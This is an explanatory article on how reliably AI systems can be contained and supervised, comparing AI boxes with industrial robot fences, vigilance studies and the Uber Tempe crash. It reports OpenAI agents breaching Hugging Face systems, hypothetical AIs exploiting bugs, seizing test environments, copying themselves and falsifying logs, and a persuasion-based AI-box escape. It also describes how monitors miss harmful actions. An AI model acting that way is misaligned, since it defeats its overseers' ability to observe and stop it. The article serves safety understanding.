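# Supervising and physically containing a powerful AI: how reliable is it?

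## What does it mean to contain an AI?

AI containment means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside a set boundary without permission. Methods range from locked rooms and disconnected cables to restricted software and rules about who may talk to the system. Researchers first studied containment for future machines at least as intelligent as people. By 2026 it had also become a practical matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while engineers strengthened the computing environments the models run in.

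The hope behind containment appears plainly in an old anonymous joke, in which an immensely powerful machine is thought safe because it sits behind a desk in an open room where everyone can see it. This assumes that the machine is where its body or computer is, that people nearby would see any harm it did, that they could stop it in time, and that they would want to.

All four assumptions hold well enough for a circular saw, but each needs its own argument for an AI system. The saw's blade cuts only what touches it, the operator sees the cut, a switch stops the motor, and nobody present gains from an injury. Engineers who fence off industrial robots rely on much the same facts.

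People near the computers running an AI may not see the harm it is doing. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step) breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A visitor to the data centre would have seen only racks of computers, but there were warning signs in the records of the agents' activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the activity through a new monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran this test, which made success easier.

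Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, note that some commentators take comfort in how easily anyone can interrupt AI software by powering down the hardware, citing a 2014 newspaper article by the roboticist Alan Winfield. They agree that this works for the software of their day, but argue that it won't always be enough, because a future system that understands its situation could plan around the switch. They have no experimental evidence for this argument.

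The person who can shut down an AI may not want to, because they need its output or have come to side with it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded several people to let him out even though they stood to lose money if they did.

### Where an AI system is

The other three assumptions depend on the one about place, though it seems the most harmless. If the AI is not running where its supervisors think it is, that location is a poor place from which to detect or stop harm.

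A trained model consists of its weights, an enormous collection of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. There may be one copy or ten thousand, so the model doesn't necessarily have a single location. A company with many customers loads the same weights onto many machines at once, so guarding one machine guards only one copy.

On its own, the kind of model behind a chatbot only turns text into more text. It acts on the world when other software carries out the requests in that text. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a "brain", "hands" and a session. The brain is the model plus its harness, the program that calls the model and passes on its requests. The hands are tools and sandboxes. A sandbox is a restricted software environment where a program can run without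 reaching the rest of the computer or network. The session is a running log of everything that has happened.

The engineers first kept all of this in one place. They later separated the parts, partly because customers wanted Claude to work on material inside their own private networks. The harness now works the same way whether a hand is a server, a phone or a Pokémon emulator, and Anthropic doesn't assume how many brains and hands there will be or where they will be.

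Suppose an accounting firm in Leeds uses such an agent to correct its invoices, and the model runs on a computer in a data centre in Oregon. The model outputs a line of text requesting a file. The harness sends the request to a sandbox on the firm's network, which opens the file and returns its contents as text. The model then outputs a correction, and a moment later the total on an invoice in Leeds changes. The computer in Oregon stays where it is throughout, and someone watching it would learn nothing about the invoices.

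For safety, what an AI system can reach matters more than where its computer is. Anthropic's redesign makes an agent easier to contain in two ways. Code that Claude wrote used to run in the same environment as the digital keys for the job, and the engineers moved those keys out of the sandbox's reach. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that an operator can reconstruct a whole run from the session log. The redesign also helps the agent recover from failures. If a sandbox fails, the agent can start a new one, and if the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last entry. Anthropic built this for reliability, but it also means that cutting the power to one machine may not stop the job.

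People also extend a system's reach. Even a model with no tools gives answers, and those answers can affect the world outside its containment when readers act on them.

### A definition with two halves

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks. Babcock and colleagues define containing an AGI as preventing it from tampering with its environment without authorisation and "maintaining the integrity of observations" of it during testing.

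Whether an AI is contained depends on what it is authorised to do. The invoice agent changes files thousands of miles from its computer and remains contained, because the firm gave it that job. If it then altered a payroll file in the same folder, containment would have failed, even though the agent had reached no further than before. A wall can't separate these two cases, so the boundary has to be defined by permission, and walls are one of several ways to enforce it.

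The part about observations is easier to overlook. Developers test a system to find out whether it is safe, but testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous. A system that can rewrite its own log files, or influence what a programmer sees when inspecting it, can make bad behaviour look good. Babcock and colleagues therefore ask for logs beyond the system's control and for automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong and that it cannot remove. They also want experiments that give the same result when repeated with the same inputs, so that odd behaviour can be studied, and a reset that returns the hardware to a clean state afterwards. In 2016 they knew of no available software that met all their requirements, though they thought developers could build it largely from existing techniques.

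These demands explain why they reject the air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world, as a complete answer. Unplugging the cable removes some ways for information to get in and out, but it doesn't make the test data or hardware trustworthy. The machine behind the desk could have no cable and still give the people watching it false information.

They also separate the container from the policy on its use. The container can enforce a rule about who communicates with the system and by what medium, but developers have to choose the rule, and the right choice depends on how intelligent they believe the system to be. In the older literature, the "box" includes both the hardware and software limits and the list of people who may talk to the system, so a well-engineered box is still a bad one if that list is drawn up carelessly.

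Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use "containment" more broadly, to mean any measure that restricts an AI's effect on the world enough to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. This includes limits built into the system, which they call confinement, as well as other AIs that hold it in check and measures taken by the rest of society. They add that confinement does not necessarily increase safety, since some researchers have argued that a connected AI would be safer in certain circumstances.

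"Containing" AI also has a looser political sense. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports that Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued for "containing" AI through government licences for powerful systems. The article links the word to the American Cold War policy of limiting Soviet expansion. Licensing governs who may build a technology, but it doesn't settle how to keep a particular machine within bounds once it is built, which is the problem the desk is supposed to solve.

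### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it aims at

Unlike everything described so far, alignment depends on what the system is trying to achieve. The term refers both to how closely a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend and to the work of bringing them into line. In its August statement, OpenAI says that alignment "reduces the likelihood of harmful or unauthorized actions", while security measures "limit what AI systems can access or affect". An aligned invoice agent leaves the payroll file alone even when it has access to the folder, whereas a contained one cannot access the file, whatever its aims.

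OpenAI lists monitoring as a safeguard separate from containment, used to detect worrying behaviour and allow a response. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the same division into alignment training, containment and monitoring in guidelines that the company published in September 2026. Under the 2016 definition, however, trustworthy observation is half of containment. A company that announces its containment held may therefore mean only that nothing got out, not that it could reliably observe the AI.

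An AI system could press against its limits without any malice. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only objective is a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. To that system, a bug in the game is as much a part of its world as running and jumping, and if exploiting the bug yields more points than good play, doing so serves the objective better. The same reasoning applies to bugs in the software surrounding the game. They say the result might be harmless or might be quite a problem. They also argue that, for a wide range of goals, though not all, it would be useful for a system to pass tests, gain control of the test environment and copy itself to other computers.

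Barrett and Baum use a fault tree to show how the two safeguards fit together. Engineers use these diagrams, in nuclear safety among other fields, to work out which events must combine to cause an accident. The accident in this tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It happens only if six conditions, in two groups, are all met. In the first group, superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the AI that starts the process, and containment fails. In the second, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

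In theory, then, either perfect containment or perfect alignment would make the other unnecessary. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the tree because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree also doesn't show whether containment and alignment fail independently, and there is reason to doubt that they do, because a system with unsafe goals has a motive to test its containment.

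Neither safeguard is perfect, so developers have to decide how much to rely on each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a balance that changes over a model's life. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once staff and customers are using the model, it relies more on alignment and controls on the wider system. This shift is hard to avoid because customers use agents to change things on their computers, and the sandbox has to allow those changes. OpenAI concedes in the same post that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. A company has little motive to invent such an admission, but OpenAI's account of how well the new safeguards work deserves more caution.

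Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, similarly pairs containment with alignment. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues that a system able to keep improving itself would need to be contained and aligned "constantly, in perpetuity", since a check on today's version is little evidence about next month's.

### Two cartoons about the box

The webcomic xkcd, by Randall Munroe, has joked about the AI box at least twice, and in both strips the AI's aims, rather than the box, keep it contained.

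xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) shows two regular characters, Cueball and Black Hat, beside a laptop wired to a small box labelled "Superintelligent AI" and "Do not open". Cueball explains that such an AI could talk anyone into letting it out. Black Hat opens the box straight away, without any persuasion. A glowing star floats out, says it liked the box and asks to go back. When Black Hat refuses, the star fills the panel with a blaze of light, and he quickly puts it back.

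Like the desk joke, the strip treats the AI as a single object in a single place, so that opening the lid releases it and closing the lid is enough to contain it. But the strip drops the assumption that the people present would want to keep the AI in. A man opens the box because he likes opening things, and the AI doesn't have to persuade him. Everyone survives because this AI prefers to stay in its box. explain xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment*, a fan-written commentary, connects the punchline to real proposals for limited AIs with no inclination to leave, on the theory that "stay put and answer questions" may be an easier goal to specify than good conduct in the wider world. Researchers call an AI that may only answer questions an oracle, and if it also preferred to remain one, its own alignment would keep it contained.

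xkcd's *Superintelligent AIs* (2022) does without a box altogether. Three AIs hover around Cueball and another character, Megan, and hold forth on favourite topics of AI researchers. One is explaining what Alan Turing really meant by his test of machine intelligence, another has a new version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, and the remaining one is musing about an AI in a box. The caption observes that AI researchers had created them all, so nobody should have been surprised. The joke assumes that machines take over the preoccupations of their makers, and that these preoccupations are tiresome at worst. In the *Mario* example the makers cared about playing the game well, and what the system took over was the score.

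## When does a physical barrier make a machine safe?

An industrial robot closely resembles the machine behind the desk. It is usually bolted to one spot in full view of the factory, and it hurts people mainly by hitting or crushing them. If physically confining a machine can make it safe, it should work for an industrial robot.

Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) explains that such an arm may weigh more than an adult and will keep swinging even if something is in its path, unless its designers add safeguards.

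### Fences, gates and light curtains

The main safeguard is a fence around the area the robot arm can reach. Workers still have to go in to clear jams and make repairs, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Occupational Health & Safety (2018), a trade magazine, calls this the most common arrangement and says the interlock should generally cut the main power to the motors. That way the arm stops even if the robot's program has a fault.

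Some fences also have curtains to block flying debris and welding glare, which can hurt people well outside the arm's reach. ISHN, another trade magazine, lists light curtains, laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats as other ways to control access.

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening. The robot stops when someone breaks a beam. Because the curtain doesn't physically block people, it has to be far enough from the robot for the stop to finish before the person arrives. Drives and Controls gives the formula for this distance from the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for placing such devices. The formula multiplies the speed of an approaching body or hand by the time the machine needs to stop, then adds allowances. For an approach speed of 2 metres a second and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, the curtain must be 0.8 metres away before allowances.

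### Robots that share the floor with people

Collaborative robots work beside people, often without a fence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. The 2011 edition named four methods of collaboration but gave almost no detail on how to carry them out. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added that detail in 2016.

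In the first of the four methods, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, a person leads the robot's arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as people approach. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but keeps the force and pressure below set limits.

The 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. The formula for the safe distance between a person and a robot is now in a binding annex. The contact limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, are in an annex that is formally only guidance, but the main text refers to it, and firms that install robots must now measure contact forces. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, also says the specification's content has been incorporated, although ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a companion document on its product page.

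### How far away is far enough?

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, set out the formula for the protective separation distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its stopping distance once it does. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

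Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. These figures are illustrative.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | assumed | 0.20 |
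| Allowances for reach and measurement error | assumed | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.14 |

If the robot begins to react when the person is 1.14 metres away, it will stop before they meet. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to that distance, because both keep moving. If the person runs at twice the assumed speed, the required distance rises to 1.78 metres.

The calculated separation distance is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about how fast the person moves. Bricher and Müller report that where no sensor measures a person's speed, engineers must assume 1.6 metres a second at separations above half a metre and 2 metres a second below that. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead assumes 0.8 metres a second, because its workspace is small. With its other inputs, that gives about 33 centimetres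 before adding the robot's stopping distance. Using the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres a second would add another 18 centimetres.

Engineers can measure the reaction time. Bricher and Müller had a robot's controller flash a light bulb in front of the camera used to detect people, and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the computer then had to process a second picture.

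A robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. The installation in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at normal speed while both fields are empty. It slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, so it moves at half speed when they are halfway across, and it stops when they enter the protective field.

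### Deaths and injuries around robots

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal workplace injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots over those 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power, and in 24 someone was maintaining it at the time. The maintenance was often a small job. Of the 17 cases where the records described it, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

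The total depends on how "robot" is defined, and there is no agreed definition. According to EHS Today, researchers at the same government institute had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The records mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain in only about a quarter of Layne's cases, so it is unknown how many of the 41 people died inside one.

Two cases show how a barrier can be in place and still not protect someone. In 1981 a Japanese maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. He then set the arm moving by accident, Hackaday reports, and his colleagues didn't know how to turn it off. Three years later an American die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of a robot pinned him against a safety pole. He had 15 years' experience in his trade, and many considered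 him among the best at working with the plant's robots, according to *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986).

An interlock can detect that a door is closed, but not whether the space behind it is empty. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker entered a machine to find a fault in a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck and badly injured the worker.

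Something similar seems to have happened at a South Korean food factory in September 2026. Seoul Shinmun's *Worker in His 40s Crushed by Robot Dies* (2026) reports that two men went under a stopped robot to inspect it. Police believe that one came out, assumed the other had followed, and restarted it. *Robot Restarted With Worker Still Inside* (Seol, 2026) reports the company's account that staff told everyone to leave before the restart but failed to notice a man still tidying goods on a pallet. He died four days later. The accounts differ on why he was there, but in both, someone restarted the robot without knowing he was still there.

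People sometimes switch the safeguard off. After a robot arm killed Ronald Adams at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in 2025, his widow sued, alleging that somebody had electronically disabled a safety interlock. *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a report in the Serbian newspaper Novosti based on the Detroit News, adds that the machine's supplier blames Stellantis for not following safe working procedures. A court has yet to decide the case.

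Layne concludes that the best protection against traditional robots is to respect the guarded area and, for any non-routine job, to shut the power off completely and lock it off. A lock on the switch would prevent a colleague from restarting the robot by mistake, which a fence can't do.

Most injuries are far less serious. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims. Of these, 85 per cent involved only medical costs and no more than a week off work, and one was for a death. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents reported to the US safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. The severe cases were mainly finger amputations and broken bones.

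Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that new safety standards may have contributed, but they had no comparison group and no count of the people working near robots. Their data also can't be used to work out how much a cage helps. Of the claims, 14 per cent involved caged robots and 31 per cent uncaged ones, but the rest didn't specify, and injuries that cages prevented don't appear in the data.

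### Could you outrun Optimus?

In August 2021 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would build a humanoid robot, later known as Optimus. The Drive quotes him as saying "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". He hoped nobody would need to, and added that anyone who could run faster than five miles an hour would be fine. Fortune (2021) reports that the robot, which had not yet been built, would stand 5 feet 8 inches tall, carry 45 pounds and lift 150.

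Limiting a robot's speed and strength is a respectable safety measure, and power and force limiting is based on it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a class with lighter requirements for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the edition also specifies a test of the maximum force such a robot can exert. Musk said only that a person could "most likely" overpower Tesla's humanoid robot, which is meant to lift roughly the weight of an adult.

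Five miles an hour is about 2.2 metres a second, which is faster than the separation formula's walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. A robot moving at that speed would catch someone walking away with a five-metre start in about eight seconds. A fit adult could escape by running, but a toddler, a wheelchair user or someone asleep could not. Musk expected some of these robots to work in homes, where such people live. ISO 10218 wouldn't cover those robots, since it excludes consumer products for domestic use and robots that serve the public.

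Musk's assurance also concerned only one robot at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022) reports his plan to make Optimus by the millions, and in Fortune (2023) he suggested that humanoid robots might outnumber people. Being able to overpower one robot is less reassuring if six in the same room are running the same faulty software.

Musk was talking about the robot's body, and making a robot slow and weak does not slow down any messages its software can send. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy starts from Musk's remark and then considers sealing an AI inside its hardware. He thinks secure, long-term confinement is unlikely to be possible, and offers his proposals as a way to give researchers a little more time.

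### From moving arms to messages

A fence suits an industrial robot because engineers know how far the arm reaches and how fast it moves, because the robot harms people only by touching them or throwing something at them, and because it doesn't look for a way round the fence. An AI that acts through messages and networks meets each of these conditions poorly or not at all.

Nobody can draw such a system's reach on a floor plan. The invoice agent worked on a different continent from the computer it ran on, and another password would have extended its reach. The length of a robot's parts fixes how far it can reach. The closest equivalent for the agent is a list of its permissions, but that list could be wrong, and the agent's reach also depends on what people do after reading its answers.

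Speed is harder still, because the separation formula converts time into distance. When a person approaches a robot at walking pace, an extra metre gives the robot about 0.6 seconds more to stop. Putting a computer an extra thousand miles from the people it affects adds almost no time, because a message covers that distance in a fraction of a second. The formula's time terms still matter, since somebody has to notice the trouble and stop the system before the harm is complete. An engineer can look up or measure a robot's stopping time, but the time available to stop an AI agent depends on what it is doing. It was perhaps more than a day in the Hugging Face incident, but might be only a few seconds in another task.

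Physical barriers still work against harm that an AI does by contact. If an AI system controls a robot arm, the arm can't pass through a sturdy fence, and an interlock that cuts the motor power will stop it, whatever the system's goal. But the fence contains only the arm, and the system could still send a false instruction to a worker outside, who might get hurt following it. An air gap would be closer to a fence for messages, but the worker could still read the instruction on a screen.

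A good safety record depends on the condition about gaps. A robot that has repeated the same movement for ten years without passing through a hole in its fence probably won't do so tomorrow. People in factories do find ways past safeguards, usually to save time, but designers can anticipate many of their shortcuts. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised standard, covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A system pursuing a goal, like the imagined *Mario* player that exploits bugs for points, might try routes that its designers hadn't foreseen, so ten years without an incident from a less capable system would be weak evidence about how it would behave.

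Robot engineers have already had to drop this condition in one respect, because people can break into a robot over a network. Hartmann and colleagues warn that someone with unauthorised access could reprogram a robot remotely or turn off its safety functions, endangering people nearby. The 2025 edition therefore requires installers to assess cyber threats and protect the control system against unauthorised access, neither of which the 2011 edition mentioned.

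## Can the people watching notice trouble and switch the system off in time?

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and has the authority and means to intervene. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide that it justifies a shutdown and carry the shutdown out, all before the harm is complete. The time these steps take adds to any delay in the machine itself.

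A supervisor can be good at each step and still be unreliable overall. If she succeeds at each of the four steps nine times in ten, and success at one doesn't affect her chances at the next, she completes all four about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Her delays also add up, so switching the system off quickly helps little if she has already spent an hour trying to understand a log.

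### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and had every reason to care, they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the researcher Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

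Mackworth published his first results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a six-inch pointer travel round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. It moved the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements, it skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

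People missed more skips after the first half hour and did no better for the rest of the session. Shalev calls the decline drastic. The National Academies chapter reports a decline of about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, then a slower one over the rest of the two hours. People who took the half-hour rest recovered completely. In another version, participants waited for a telephone call while they watched, and their performance rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. But performance did not change when people were warned that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more skips.

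Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. But some participants who monitored complicated displays, with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear, showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people practised for several hundred trials until spotting the signal became automatic, and their performance then held steady. Such practice may help a supervisor who is looking for the same thing every time, but it is less likely to help someone watching an AI agent, whose next harmful action may look nothing like the last one.

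The chapter also suggests that people may miss signals because they become more reluctant to report them. Researchers can measure this reluctance separately from the ability to tell signals from non-signals. In many experiments that ability hardly changed, but people became more reluctant, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. A supervisor who has just read nine hundred harmless actions has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and she will nearly always be right.

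Mackworth's clock test was easier than supervising an AI agent in one way, because his participants knew exactly what a skip looked like, while a supervisor often doesn't know what trouble will look like. It was harder in another, because they had only a moment to see the skip, while a supervisor can scroll back through a log and reread an entry.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. The exceptions suggest that the half-hour limit doesn't always hold, but few designers would want to rely on them. She then raised a harder problem, which is who notices when the alarm stops working. A classic way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down the readings,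 but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Knowing enough to judge

A supervisor who sees an action still has to work out whether it is bad. Bainbridge, writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, thought designers had given the operator an "impossible task". They install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, and then they ask a person to check those decisions as they happen. The operator can't do that, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

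Suppose the log shows that the invoice agent in Leeds changed a total from £4,120 to £4,210. The agent may have corrected two transposed digits or introduced the mistake itself. To find out, the supervisor has to open the purchase order and do the sum, which is the work the firm bought the agent to avoid. If she doesn't, she is checking only that the entry looks like the agent's usual work.

Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even where this is less efficient. This helps, but it gives up some of the benefit of automating. She also saw that supervising weakens the skills it depends on. An operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself becomes inexperienced again, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift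 to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor responding to an alarm has had no such preparation.

People also tend to trust automation more than it deserves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two forms of this. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision with an automated aid overlooks a problem because the aid did not point it out, or follows the aid's advice when it is wrong.

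Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A second supervisor may therefore help less than hoped, since both people may defer to what the same screen shows.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video of the operator. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System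 and Pedestrian* (2019), except the latest moment for braking, which is calculated from its figures.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, but the software never identifies her as one |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
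| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and, by design, holds off braking for a second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, likely enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Apart from the short time available, the Uber operator's task was about as easy as supervision gets. The danger was visible through the windscreen, and braking for a pedestrian takes no deliberation. She had full authority to brake, and Uber's rules required her to keep a foot hovering over the pedal. The only difficult step was noticing the pedestrian, and that step failed. A television programme had been streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the drive looking down. Earlier in the trip, on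 the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Her record did not suggest carelessness, since she had no reprimands and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. Uber had the means to check whether its operators were watching the road but did not supervise them properly.

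Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path with its own braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The braking would have begun only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car would have given her time to get out of its way. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got broadly similar results on a test track with a real car and a motorised dummy.

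Uber then left Volvo's braking on during tests and gradually removed the one-second wait from its own software. These changes matched advice Bainbridge had given 35 years earlier. She wrote that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

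A person supervising the same car from a desk would have had the same few seconds, minus any delay in the video link, so Bainbridge's advice applies at least as strongly to remote supervision.

### Ten thousand actions a day

Supervising a software agent usually means reading about what it has done. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A supervisor reads a random tenth of them and recognises 80 per cent of the harmful ones she reads. On average, she catches 0.8 harmful actions a day and misses the other 9.2.

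Reading a tenth of the actions, or 1,000, at 30 seconds each already takes her more than eight hours, without the breaks that Mackworth's results support. If she alternates half an hour of reading with half an hour of something else, she can read about 480 in an eight-hour day. At that pace, reading all 10,000 would take 21 people, and together they would still miss two harmful actions a day.

The obvious improvement is to let software choose what she reads. The table compares several arrangements, with figures chosen for illustration.

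| What the supervisor reads | Actions read | Harmful ones among them | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 500 chosen by good software | 500 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| The same 500, but she recognises only half | 500 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 500 chosen by poor software | 500 | 3 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

With good software she reads half as much as before and catches nine times as many harmful actions. She may also detect them more accurately, because the National Academies chapter reports that people detect signals more accurately when signals are more frequent. Nearly one in fifty of the 500 selected actions is harmful, compared with one in a thousand in the random sample, which is ten times rarer than the skips in the clock test.

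She also can't catch a harmful action that the software never shows her, however carefully she reads, and automation bias may lead her to treat everything it leaves out as safe. Her own judgement may slip too, because most of the selected actions are still false alarms. After a few hundred of those, she may start approving actions with little scrutiny, as in the fourth row.

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm is broken. A supervisor could check the software by reading a sample of the actions it left out, but this is slow. In the third row, one harmful action a day is hidden among 9,500 that nobody reads. If she read 100 of those each day and recognised 80 per cent of the harmful ones she read, she would take about four months on average to find one.

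Planting fake harmful actions in the queue is a faster way to measure how many the supervisor recognises. It might also keep her alert, because people who train with frequent signals do better even after signals become rare. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

Catching one harmful action may be enough to have the agent stopped. If the ten actions are independent, checking the random tenth gives about a 57 per cent chance of catching at least one on a given day. This is useful against harm that builds up slowly, such as an agent overpaying suppliers by a few pounds at a time, but not much use if a single action can do serious damage.

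A supervisor can't read as fast as the agent acts. At ten thousand actions a day, the agent takes one every 8.6 seconds around the clock, so it completes three or four more in the 30 seconds or so she needs to read one. She could prevent harm only if the agent waited for her approval, and approving each day's actions would take one person about 83 hours. A firm could require approval only for actions that it can't reverse, such as payments. That would save a great deal of time, but the firm would have to list those actions correctly in advance.

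People can still be useful supervisors. The 30 hours' warning from OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident would give a person plenty of time to read a log, phone a colleague and stop a job. In that arrangement, software monitors the AI and a person judges what it flags, roughly as Bainbridge recommended.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

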